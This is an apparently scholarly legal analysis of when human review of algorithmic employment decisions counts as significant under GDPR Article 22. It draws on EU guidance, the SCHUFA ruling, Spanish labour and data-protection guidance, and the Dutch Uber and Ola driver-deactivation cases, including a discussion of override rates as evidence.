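# Significant human intervention in algorithmic HR decisions: legal criteria and the measurement of overrides

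## Why human intervention matters in automated employment decisions

Automated employment decisions are decisions about hiring, pay, shifts, discipline or dismissal that an employer bases wholly or partly on software output. Sometimes no person takes part, but often someone in the personnel department sees the output and approves it. Many laws treat the decision differently depending on how much that person contributed.

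A retailer might have 900 applicants for a few supervisor jobs. Its software scores each application from 0 to 100 and labels everyone below 60 unsuitable, which here means 740 people. A recruiter then clicks "reject" 740 times. If this takes three hours, each applicant gets about fifteen seconds. The company's records will show that a recruiter rejected them. But the recruiter may not have opened a single CV, may have no permission to move anyone up the list, and may not know what the score measures. In that case, it is hard to say what the click added, or whether the decision was made by the recruiter or by whoever set the cut-off at 60.

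A recommendation is the software's output about a person before anyone acts on it. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and makes or approves the final decision.

### What Article 22 restricts

In the European Union, human intervention matters because Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. A rejected job applicant loses no legal right, but the GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment "without any human intervention" among its examples of what the article covers.

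Although Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as a "right", regulators decided early on that applicants do not have to claim it. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an EU advisory body of national data protection authorities, treated the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. It took this position in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), usually cited as WP251. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) later agreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, describing the article as a prohibition in principle.

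An employer may still take a solely automated decision, but only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The conditions are tighter if the decision is based on sensitive data such as health or trade union membership.

The contract exception is probably the most useful one for recruitment. The Working Party gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find the suitable ones without first using software to sift out irrelevant ones. Automated shortlisting may then be necessary. The example covers only a volume that staff could not realistically read, and software that removes irrelevant applications without ranking plausible ones. The Working Party also wrote that automation is not "necessary"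 where an effective and less intrusive method exists. Our retailer would have a harder time showing necessity, because two people could read its 900 applications in about a week.

An employer whose decisions are not solely automated needs no exception to the GDPR's restriction on such decisions. It also does not have to give applicants the specific explanation of the logic and likely consequences that the GDPR requires for solely automated decisions. The ordinary data protection rules still apply, and the Working Party recommended giving the explanation anyway, as good practice. Even so, employers have an incentive to add a human click at the end of the process, whether or not it involves meaningful review.

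### The test for human involvement

Read literally, "solely" would let an employer take a decision out of Article 22 by having a person click to approve it. The Working Party's guidance closes this loophole as far as guidance can. Under it, an employer cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely passes on the software's results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

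For a recruiter, authority means being able to move a rejected applicant to the interview list and have that decision stand. Competence means knowing enough about the job and the score to notice when the score is wrong. The relevant data include the application itself, not only the score that summarises it. The Working Party did not list time as a requirement, but enough time is arguably implied, because nobody can weigh a whole application in fifteen seconds.

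The Working Party also gave an example of a decision that Article 22 does not cover. Software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) repeats the test and the example, and adds that many decisions people think of as automated involve some human intervention. The AEPD says this intervention must be active, not just symbolic.

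Human intervention is significant when the review meets this standard. A decision made without such review is solely automated, even if a person formally approved it. Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without considering whether they are right. Since its recent reform, UK law has used the term "meaningful human involvement", and Spanish guidance on algorithms at work has its own list of criteria.

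An employer can document a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training record, but the reviewer's actual influence on the result is much harder to document. A recruiter with full authority who agrees with all 740 rejections may have read every application and found the software right, or read none. The Working Party told employers to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. It did not say how to measure the degree of involvement.

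### Review before the decision and review on request

The timing of human review matters as much as its quality. Suppose the retailer takes the recruiter out of the process and lets the software send the 740 rejections on a Monday. On Thursday, one applicant asks for a person to look again, and the reviewer reverses the rejection. The review was genuine and changed the outcome, but all of Monday's decisions were still solely automated, and the retailer needed one of the three exceptions for each.

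Article 22 does not apply to a decision if there is significant human intervention before it is made. When an employer relies on the contract exception or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide a review afterwards if the applicant requests one. The applicant can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the employer relies on a national law instead, that law must provide the same rights, as the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case.

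The Working Party's standard for the later review resembles the one for the earlier review. The reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant. This new information is an advantage because the applicant can explain, for example, a CV gap that the software counted against them. But review on request reaches only applicants who know that software rejected them and who object. If 10 of the 740 object, nobody reviews the other 730. A well-run appeals desk therefore shows that the employer provides a safeguard, but not who made the original decisions.

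### When the score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A woman the Court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked the agency what information it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

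The Court examined three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a concept the judges found broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score was calculated this way. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. On this condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It concluded that the agency that establishes the score is already taking an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score.

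Much of the judges' reasoning concerns a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the customer, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The judges saw a risk that the rules would be circumvented. On their reading, the score is unlawful unless an exception covers it, and the customer can ask the agency about the logic involved.

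The Court used the pattern of the bank's lending outcomes as evidence of how much the score determined. It did not examine whether anyone at the bank had the authority to lend despite a poor score. This matters for human review because an employer could give its recruiters full authority on paper and still draw strongly on a score, in the Court's sense, if those recruiters almost never departed from it.

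The ruling is about credit and applies to hiring only by analogy, but the analogy looks fairly close. A vendor sells applicants' scores to an employer, which rejects nearly everyone with a low score. If the same reasoning applies, the vendor has made a decision about each applicant, even if a person at the employer signs off on the result. The vendor then needs its own exception and must explain its scoring logic to applicants who ask.

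There are two reasons for caution in relying on the ruling. The case concerned two separate controllers, meaning organisations that each determine why and how they process the data. When a vendor merely runs software on an employer's instructions, the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller and the Working Party's test is probably the more important one. The Court also did not quantify "strongly". Following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but an employer that follows it in 80% of cases cannot tell from the ruling whether it meets the threshold.

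### The proposed amendment

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article now begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions; under the proposal, it would instead state that such decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception, so that an employer could rely on it even if a person could equally well have made the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, the employer would have to choose the least intrusive.

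Labour and civil rights groups objected to the proposal. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, wrote that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also saw a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The shift might matter less than this suggests, because solely automated decisions would still have to meet set conditions, but it could influence how courts treat doubtful cases. The change to the contract exception seems more important for hiring. The weakest point in the retailer's case was that two people could read 900 applications in a week, and under the proposal that would no longer count against it.

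National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have accepted only part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restored the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions but kept the looser contract exception. Governments did not adopt that draft at the time. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Czech industry association, a group of eight states led by Germany asked for more time.

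The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the final wording may differ from the June draft. Talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026). In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, which gives some idea of the position Parliament might take (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported the view in a European Trade Union Institute study that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. For now, the existing Article 22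 remains the law.

Neither the Commission's explanation of its amendment nor the June draft redefines "solely", so the question of what counts as significant human intervention would remain after the reform. But an employer that could lawfully automate its rejections would have less reason to pay for human review before a decision, and applicants would depend more on review at their request.

### Overrides and automation bias

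An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed, so a recruiter who reviews 900 recommendations and departs from 18 has a rate of 2%. The direction of the overrides also matters. In the SCHUFA case, the important fact was that a bank seldom lent to people with low scores. Frequent refusals of people with high scores would not have changed that fact. Multi-stage hiring needs more careful formulas based on the same idea.

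Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Because of this bias, a recruiter's formal authority to reverse any rejection does not establish that human intervention is significant, since the recruiter may still defer to the score out of habit without noticing.

Anyone judging a pipeline like the retailer's needs to know what a reviewer must be able to do before the law treats the decision as more than automated, and how an employer, a regulator or a court can tell whether reviewers actually do it. Legislators and judges have mostly worked on the first question. Answering the second takes evidence from the workplace. The override rate is the obvious figure to start with, but a rate of 2% is what one would expect both from a careful recruiter with very good software and from a recruiter who hardly looked.

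## Spain's guidance on algorithms at work

In May 2022 Spain's Ministry of Labour published a guide for employers that use algorithms to hire, schedule, assess, promote or dismiss people. Gemma Galdon Clavell coordinated the committee of five experts that wrote it. The other members were Adrián Todolí Signes, Anna Ginès i Fabrellas, Javier Sánchez Monedero and Ana Belén Muñoz Ruiz. The guide collects the information duties that data protection and labour law already impose, without adding new ones, and gives the committee's reading of them, which a court is free to reject. It also briefly defines "significant" human intervention and gives an example that covers much ordinary recruitment.

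### The definition of "significant"

*Algorithmic information in the workplace* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), the guide's English edition, treats human intervention as significant if the person has competence and authority over the decision and knows all the available information. If the person merely replicates the algorithm's decision, the employer must treat the process as fully automated. This test is close to the one in the EU guidelines, WP251.

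The English edition is a little weaker than the Spanish original, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral* (2022), because it requires the reviewer to be aware of the information, while the original requires the reviewer to weigh it (*valore*). A recruiter who reads every CV and then clicks "reject" on all the low scores without further thought arguably meets the English wording but not the Spanish.

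"Competence" is ambiguous too. The Spanish word *competencia* can mean skill, but in legal usage it often means the power to decide, which is how Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) uses it. If the committee also meant power, its definition repeats that requirement and omits skill. Elsewhere in the guide, the committee writes that staff who monitor or apply a system must have, or receive, the training to understand its logic and its decisions.

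### The ten best candidates

In the committee's example, an algorithm selects the ten best candidates for a vacancy and automatically rules out everyone else. People then assess the ten and choose who gets the job. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say this process involves an automated decision, even though the employer might call it a human one, because no person took part in ruling out the other candidates.

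The retailer with 900 applicants has the same problem on a larger scale. Its software puts 160 people above the cut-off. Suppose three managers spend a week reading all 160 applications and interviewing thirty people. This may well amount to significant intervention for the 160, but the 740 people below the cut-off are rejected without it, so the retailer needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for each of those rejections.

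The Spanish original states the principle more precisely. Human intervention must appear in each of the separate decisions that make up the process (*cada una de las decisiones parceladas*), not only in some part of it. This matters beyond shortlisting because the committee lists software for several stages of hiring, including chatbots and psychometric tests for interviews, and models that tailor the salary offer. If a manager freely chooses a candidate and a model then sets the salary, the salary is arguably a separate decision that needs its own review.

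The committee does not specify how finely to divide the process. Its list of selection tools also includes software that targets job advertisements at particular social network users. Someone who never sees the advertisement loses a chance at the job, but this probably does not affect them as seriously as Article 22 requires.

The committee's definition should lead to the same result as its example even if an employer argues that its software only ranks applicants and rejects nobody. If the software ranks all 900 applicants and a recruiter reads from the top and stops after ten, the recruiter has weighed no information about the other 890. The result would change only for people further down the list whose applications the recruiter actually read and could have moved up.

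### Who has a right to the information

In Spain, the classification determines who can find out how the algorithm works. The individual right to this information comes from the GDPR. A separate, collective right comes from a 2021 law on delivery riders, which added Article 64.4.d to the Workers' Statute, Spain's basic employment law. The article requires a company to inform its works council of the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect certain decisions about staff (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). De la Iglesia Aza (2025) explains in *El control del poder del algoritmo en el ámbito laboral* that this right is not limited to delivery platforms.

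| | Individual right | Collective right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | GDPR Articles 13, 14 and 15, with Article 22 | Workers' Statute, Article 64.4.d |
| Who receives the information | The worker or applicant | The workers' legal representatives |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job that an algorithm affects |
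| If human intervention is significant | The right does not apply | The right still applies |
| When the employer must inform | Before processing the data | Before using the algorithm and before any change to it |

The collective right covers algorithms that merely support a human decision, because the statute refers to algorithms that "affect" decisions. On de la Iglesia Aza's reading, it may also apply when the employer considered a decision but did not adopt it.

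A works council therefore does not have to argue about whether the reviewer's part was significant, but an applicant does. If the retailer maintains that a recruiter properly reviewed each rejection, it does not owe applicants the specific explanation of the algorithm's logic, and they have little information to test that claim. If the company has no worker representatives, nobody can use the collective right. Before working on the guide, Ginès i Fabrellas had called the 2021 law a missed opportunity because it contained no individual right to information.

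The collective route can be much easier, as a July 2025 ruling shows. Worker representatives at a large contact-centre company wanted the rules behind the system that assigned staff their variable days off. The company denied that it managed staff by algorithm. The Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears nationwide labour disputes, found that the company had violated the union's freedom of association and ordered it to hand over the information and pay compensation. According to de la Iglesia Aza, the judgment contains no reference to the GDPR. The union apparently won without any finding on whether a person had meaningfully reviewed the rosters.

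In her conclusions, de la Iglesia Aza nevertheless calls Article 64.4.d more of a political declaration than a real gain, arguing that the GDPR already covered the same information. That seems too harsh where a person does review the decisions, since the individual right under the GDPR then no longer applies. Her practical objection, that few worker representatives have the technical means to examine an algorithm, is stronger. The reviewer's role is easier to examine, because finding out whether a recruiter may move someone off the reject list requires no mathematics.

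### The questionnaire

The guide ends with a questionnaire to help employers meet their information duties. Question 6 is about the reviewer. The employer states whether there is qualified human intervention, and if so:

- the degree of human intervention in the final decision
- the competence and authority of the person involved
- the extent to which that person can modify the algorithm's decision

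Galdon Clavell and colleagues also say that a company must disclose the human reviewer's competence and authority "to deviate from the decision adopted by the algorithm".

These questions mainly concern the reviewer's power to reverse a decision, and none covers how often the reviewer has used it. The retailer could truthfully answer that its recruiter may reverse any rejection, even if the recruiter has reversed none in two years. The committee does not define the "degree" of intervention as a figure, and most employers would probably describe it in a sentence or two. The committee does want figures for the algorithm itself, and in question 12 the employer gives the approximate percentage of errors in how the algorithm classifies people and its performance for each profile.

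Timing may partly explain the gap. Employers must provide the information before they start using the algorithm, when the reviewer has formal powers but has had no chance to override a decision. A works council can still ask for the figure a year later.

One collective agreement that the committee cites could make such a request easier. In December 2021 the food delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with two unions, CCOO and UGT, that requires human supervision of its algorithms. Worker representatives can ask the company to have the person responsible for that supervision appear and answer questions. They could then ask how many of the algorithms' recommendations this person had examined, and in how many cases the final decision differed from the recommendation.

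### The data protection authority's criteria

The AEPD recommends assessing reviewers of any kind of automated decision on four criteria: competence, training, independence and diligence, and means. These are considerably more detailed than the Labour Ministry's definition, especially about the conditions in which the reviewer works.

For the AEPD, competence means that the person has the authority to alter the outcome or has been assigned that task. In its example, an inmate applies for parole, and the file contains an algorithm's prediction of whether the inmate will reoffend. A judge makes the decision. A prison officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision, and only ensures that the decision is carried out. An HR assistant who sends rejection letters from a list is in much the same position, even if the assistant reads the list carefully.

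Training covers the ability to evaluate the decision, the factors behind it and the system's limits. The AEPD notes that a health professional needs to work in the relevant specialty to dispute an automated diagnosis. Similarly, a recruiter who reviews rejected electricians would need to know which certificates matter for the job and whether the score takes them into account.

The third criterion concerns pressure. An organisation that has paid for an automated system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many of its decisions they can dispute. Disputing a decision may also harm the reviewer or someone else. Reviewers may defer to the system and rarely or never question its decisions, and their supervisors may have the same bias. The AEPD therefore wants continuous checks on the decision process, including the reviewer's diligence, and in some cases more than one person supervising.

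This comes close to using override frequency as evidence, but the AEPD mentions rare disagreement only as a possible effect of bias and sets no rate below which a review stops being significant. A low rate may also result from the limits the AEPD describes. If a company lets each recruiter dispute only five decisions a month, a count of five mostly reflects that limit and is very weak evidence of the recruiter's judgment.

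The fourth criterion is that the reviewer has the means to intervene. The procedure and the software must both let the reviewer step in before the decision takes effect. A recruiter with formal authority to change a result cannot use it if the screen offers only an "approve" button. The reviewer also needs suitable tools and information, including the person's data, how the organisation collected it, and any relevant context that the algorithm ignored.

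Finally, the reviewer needs enough time for each decision, a requirement that WP251 left implicit. The AEPD imagines someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Reading all 10,000 pages in an eight-hour day would mean reading about one page every three seconds. The person may also have other duties, which would leave even less time.

The same calculation works for recruitment. To read a three-page application in fifteen seconds, the retailer's recruiter would have to read twelve pages a minute. Spending five minutes on each of the 740 rejected applications would take about 62 hours, or nearly eight working days.

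An inspector can make this check using only the number of cases and the hours worked, without any record of overrides. The check can show that a full review was impossible, but not that a review took place, because a recruiter with eight free days may spend them on something else. The time needed also depends on the case. If the job requires a driving licence and an applicant states that they have none, fifteen seconds may be enough.

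### Departures from the algorithm as proof

Todolí Signes, a member of the 2022 committee, proposes looking at results as well as the reviewer's powers. In *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en la Directiva de trabajo* (2024), he argues that a digital platform should have to prove that human intervention was significant. The platform could show either that it departs from the algorithm's decisions to a statistically relevant extent, or that a person follows an independent decision process and the platform then compares the result with the algorithm's.

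Todolí Signes makes this proposal in his analysis of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on people who work through apps and websites. Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account. Todolí Signes reasons that a person who merely validates an automated decision has not "taken" it. He concludes that the article was probably not meant to ban algorithmic support for these decisions altogether. He reads it as a clearer version of Article 22 of the GDPR, whose purpose is to guarantee significant human intervention, and he bases the two forms of proof on this reading.

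This last step is the least developed. Todolí Signes attributes the idea to legal scholarship, but the footnote cites his own 2023 book, *Algoritmos productivos y extractivos*. The missing argument is presumably that if a person's decisions always match the algorithm's, an outsider cannot tell whether the person made them or merely validated the algorithm's output. The platform holds the records, so it makes sense for it to bear the burden of proof. Although he writes about platforms, the reasoning would extend to recruitment, because it rests on what "significant" means under Article 22.

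The main difficulty is the phrase "statistically relevant". Todolí Signes gives no percentage, and it is hard to see how one percentage could suit every system, because a sensible figure depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the retailer's software wrongly rejects 37 (5%) of the 740 applicants below the cut-off. A recruiter who changes no results has missed all 37. If the software makes only one mistake in 740, a very careful recruiter might change only one result. Question 12 of the ministry's questionnaire would supply part of this comparison if the employer knows the algorithm's error rate, but that rate is difficult to know when the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

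An employer could also make overrides just to pass the test. The recruiter could randomly pick 37 people from just below the cut-off and invite them to interview. The override rate would then match the error rate, although nobody had assessed the candidates.

The second form of proof avoids much of this. If the recruiter decides before seeing the score, agreement with accurate software no longer counts against the employer, and there is no reason to invent disagreements. But the recruiter has to do the whole job without the software's help, which for 740 applications means the eight working days again. An employer could apply this method to a sample, though Todolí Signes does not discuss whether this would be enough.

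For now, this is one scholar's proposal. The test does not appear in the guide he helped to write or in the AEPD's criteria.

### An override that needed a reason

A Spanish employer that departs from its algorithm's result may have to justify doing so. De la Iglesia Aza reports a May 2023 ruling by the High Court of Justice of Galicia on an internal promotion at a publicly owned company. The company usually chose whom to promote with an automated system that scored employees' competences. The system selected a woman, but the company passed her over because she had previously been released from her normal duties to do union work. She sued, and the court held that departing from the algorithm's result without a justified reason was discriminatory and violated her fundamental rights.

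De la Iglesia Aza infers from this ruling a general rule that an employer that rejects the candidate chosen by an automated system must give sufficient reasons, or the decision may count as discriminatory. She expects the ruling to encourage the use of algorithms if the Supreme Court adopts the same view. The ruling can also plausibly be read more narrowly, because passing someone over for past union work would be discriminatory with or without an algorithm, and the score may have served mainly as evidence that the rejected candidate was the best one.

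This case shows a weakness in any test that only counts departures from the algorithm. Under the first of the two forms of proof that Todolí Signes proposes, this override would count in the company's favour, although it harmed the worker and was unlawful. The broader reading would also give reviewers a reason to agree with the algorithm. If recruiters must justify every departure in writing but not approvals, approving is quicker and legally safer. An employer could reduce that pressure by requiring a short written reason in both cases.

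## Uber drivers dismissed for suspected fraud

In Spain, mostly guidance and scholarship have addressed what a reviewer really contributes, but Dutch judges had to decide this in a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. A first-instance court accepted that people at Uber had made the decisions. Two years later, given much the same description of the review, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the decisions were solely automated for three of the four drivers.

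### How Uber closed the accounts

In October 2020 the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon. Uber had flagged each of them for "fraudulent activity", which they denied. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, the union alleged that Uber had neither shown the drivers its evidence nor let them appeal.

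The drivers learned of the decision when Uber messaged them that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The decision was final. Only the third driver's message described the behaviour in question, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber described a two-stage process. Software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect several kinds of fraud and produced a signal. Employees in Uber's operational risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* case summary. The signal was thus a recommendation that the two employees reviewed.

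As described, this review is much better than the one the retailer's recruiter gave the 740 rejected applicants. Each of the two reviewers could block a deactivation, and the protocols told both to look beyond the software. Uber also stressed the reviewers' expertise. A spokesperson quoted by the HR news site UNLEASH (2021) referred to "manual reviews by our specialist team". In 2023 Uber added that its teams were specially trained to spot behaviour that could affect riders' safety. Such behaviour overlaps only partly with fraud.

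### Two judgments in early 2021

On 11 March 2021, after hearing both sides, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not made solely automated decisions about the four drivers. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) attribute this finding to a rule of Dutch civil procedure under which courts treat a party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team. Because the court accepted that description, it also denied them an explanation of the software's logic.

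Uber told Computer Weekly that the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement" in its processes (*Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). The organisations backing the drivers told Vice that the March rulings "unduly put the burden of proof on workers". Their complaint had some merit, because the drivers could have denied Uber's account but could hardly say where it was wrong when they had never seen the team at work.

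Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. That conclusion now seems premature because, although nobody had disputed that the team existed, the court had not tested what its members did with each driver's file.

A separate case involved five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Uber did not appear, so the same court gave judgment by default and ordered it to reinstate all six (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021). The court declared that Uber had based its decisions solely on automated processing. The judgment dates from 24 February, according to lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, but the press reported it in April, which made it look like a reversal of the March ruling.

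Uber said it had not known about the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered". In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Whoever is right, Uber's description of the judgment is partly fair, because a Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. Since nobody contradicted the drivers in February, the default judgment is very weak evidence about Uber's reviewers. The March judgment is not much stronger, because nobody contradicted Uber on the main point.

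### The appeal ruling of April 2023

The four drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary lists the ruling as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, but the number may be 793. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a case note on that day's three rulings against Uber and Ola, cites 793 for the refusal of one driver's request.

The court first found that the decisions clearly affected the drivers, because Uber had ended their contracts and they could no longer earn money through the app. It then found that Uber had profiled the drivers, meaning it had used data about them to analyse or predict their performance, reliability and behaviour. Uber had not sufficiently disputed this.

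Uber maintained that one or more people from its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after receiving a signal. The court found that Uber had not shown the investigation to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", though it did not find Uber's claim false. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised Ekker, also quotes this phrase from the ruling.

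Uber had not explained how the reviewers had influenced the decisions on the first, second and fourth drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber apparently could not offer examples or numbers from other cases either. It might have shown, for instance, that the team sometimes spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

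BDK Advokati point out that Uber's privacy notice at the time listed deactivating users found to have committed fraud as an example of automated decision-making. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that two people made every such decision.

The third driver lost. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court therefore found actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. The software and protocols were apparently the same for all four drivers, so the different outcome seems to be due to the interview.

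An interview is reasonable but indirect evidence of significant human intervention. It gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for an odd series of trips, and it leaves a record that a court can check. But a reviewer can hold an interview after making up their mind, and can also examine trip records thoroughly without phoning anyone. If Uber's team examined the other three drivers' records that thoroughly, the court was wrong about what happened, although it was still right that Uber had not proved it.

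The court's wording concerned what Uber had failed to show, but the ruling is often reported more strongly. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says the court found that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act".

### Who had to prove that the review was real

Uber lost because it had explained too little. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, so one would expect the drivers to have had to prove their claim that there was no meaningful review. Zwenneblog (2023) asked whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof.

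The court may not have needed to reverse the burden of proof. A court can leave the burden with the claimant and still expect the party that holds the facts to give details when it denies the claim. This reading fits BDK Advokati's account, in which the drivers alleged that the human review had no substance and Uber's denial was not detailed enough to count. For an employer, the practical result is almost the same as a reversal, because it will probably lose if it says only that a team looked at the case.

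This approach also eases the circular problem facing Spanish applicants, who need information about the process to show that they are entitled to that information. According to Metikoš, the court read the right to an explanation just as narrowly, but if the company has to describe the review first, the driver at least has something to challenge.

Metikoš would rather remove the circle by reading the right to an explanation more broadly. He argues that the GDPR's wording allows this and cites a 2020 ruling in which Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation although the decision in question was not solely automated. This reading would have helped the third driver, who lost the right to an explanation because Uber had held an interview. The significance of human review would still matter, because the prohibition in Article 22 depends on it.

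An employer could object that this is unfair, because a team that examined every file carefully but kept no notes would also have lost. It is hard to feel much sympathy for a large company here, because the GDPR separately requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Todolí Signes wants platforms to prove significant human intervention with statistics or an independent decision process, but the Dutch court accepted one undisputed interview as enough.

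### Ola's fines and fraud scores

Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent, faced a similar case from British drivers. Its systems automatically deducted money from drivers for rides they classed as invalid. In March 2021 the District Court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to such information. The court found no significant effect on drivers from Ola's system for detecting irregularities or from its earnings profiles.

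The drivers obtained more on appeal. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola ruling reports that the company had wrongly refused their requests, which included a "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. No person reviewed Ola's automated fines before they were deducted, so they raised no dispute like the one over the Kraków team.

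### Penalties and a new fine

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and their weights, at least at an aggregate level. By October 2023 it had not done so for two of the drivers. On 5 October the District Court found that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU.

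Uber did send more information about its human review. It argued again that the decisions had not been automated, but the judge would not reopen that question. Details about the reviewers could have helped Uber most before April 2023. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. Personnel Today reported Uber's defence that it had to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the flags. The worry about secrecy has some basis, because a driver who knows the exact fraud rules can avoid triggering them.

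On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL attributes the violation to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

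The fine and the 2023 ruling concern different points in the process. The Court of Appeal examined the final decision to remove a driver, in which Uber said its risk team took part. For suspected fraud, the AP penalised the earlier temporary block. Even an excellent review in Kraków could not have made that block a human decision. Similarly, in the Spanish guide's example, a careful choice among ten finalists does not make the software's earlier rejection of other applicants a human decision.

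Another lawsuit extends the argument to pay. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its 2026 summons, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International claims that Uber violates Article 22 when its system decides which driver is offered a trip and what that driver is paid for it. The foundation's own economists estimate that 48% of drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Nobody could review every trip offer in advance, so Uber will presumably have to argue that the effect on drivers is too small or that an exception applies.

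### What override figures would have added

The Court of Appeal judged the risk team from Uber's description of it and had no override data. The court noted the lack of figures on conversations with drivers, but figures on how often the team cleared flagged drivers might have helped Uber more. Suppose ERAF flagged 1,000 drivers in a year and the team cleared 150 of them. That 15% override rate would make it hard to call the team's work symbolic in general, even if its members never phoned anyone.

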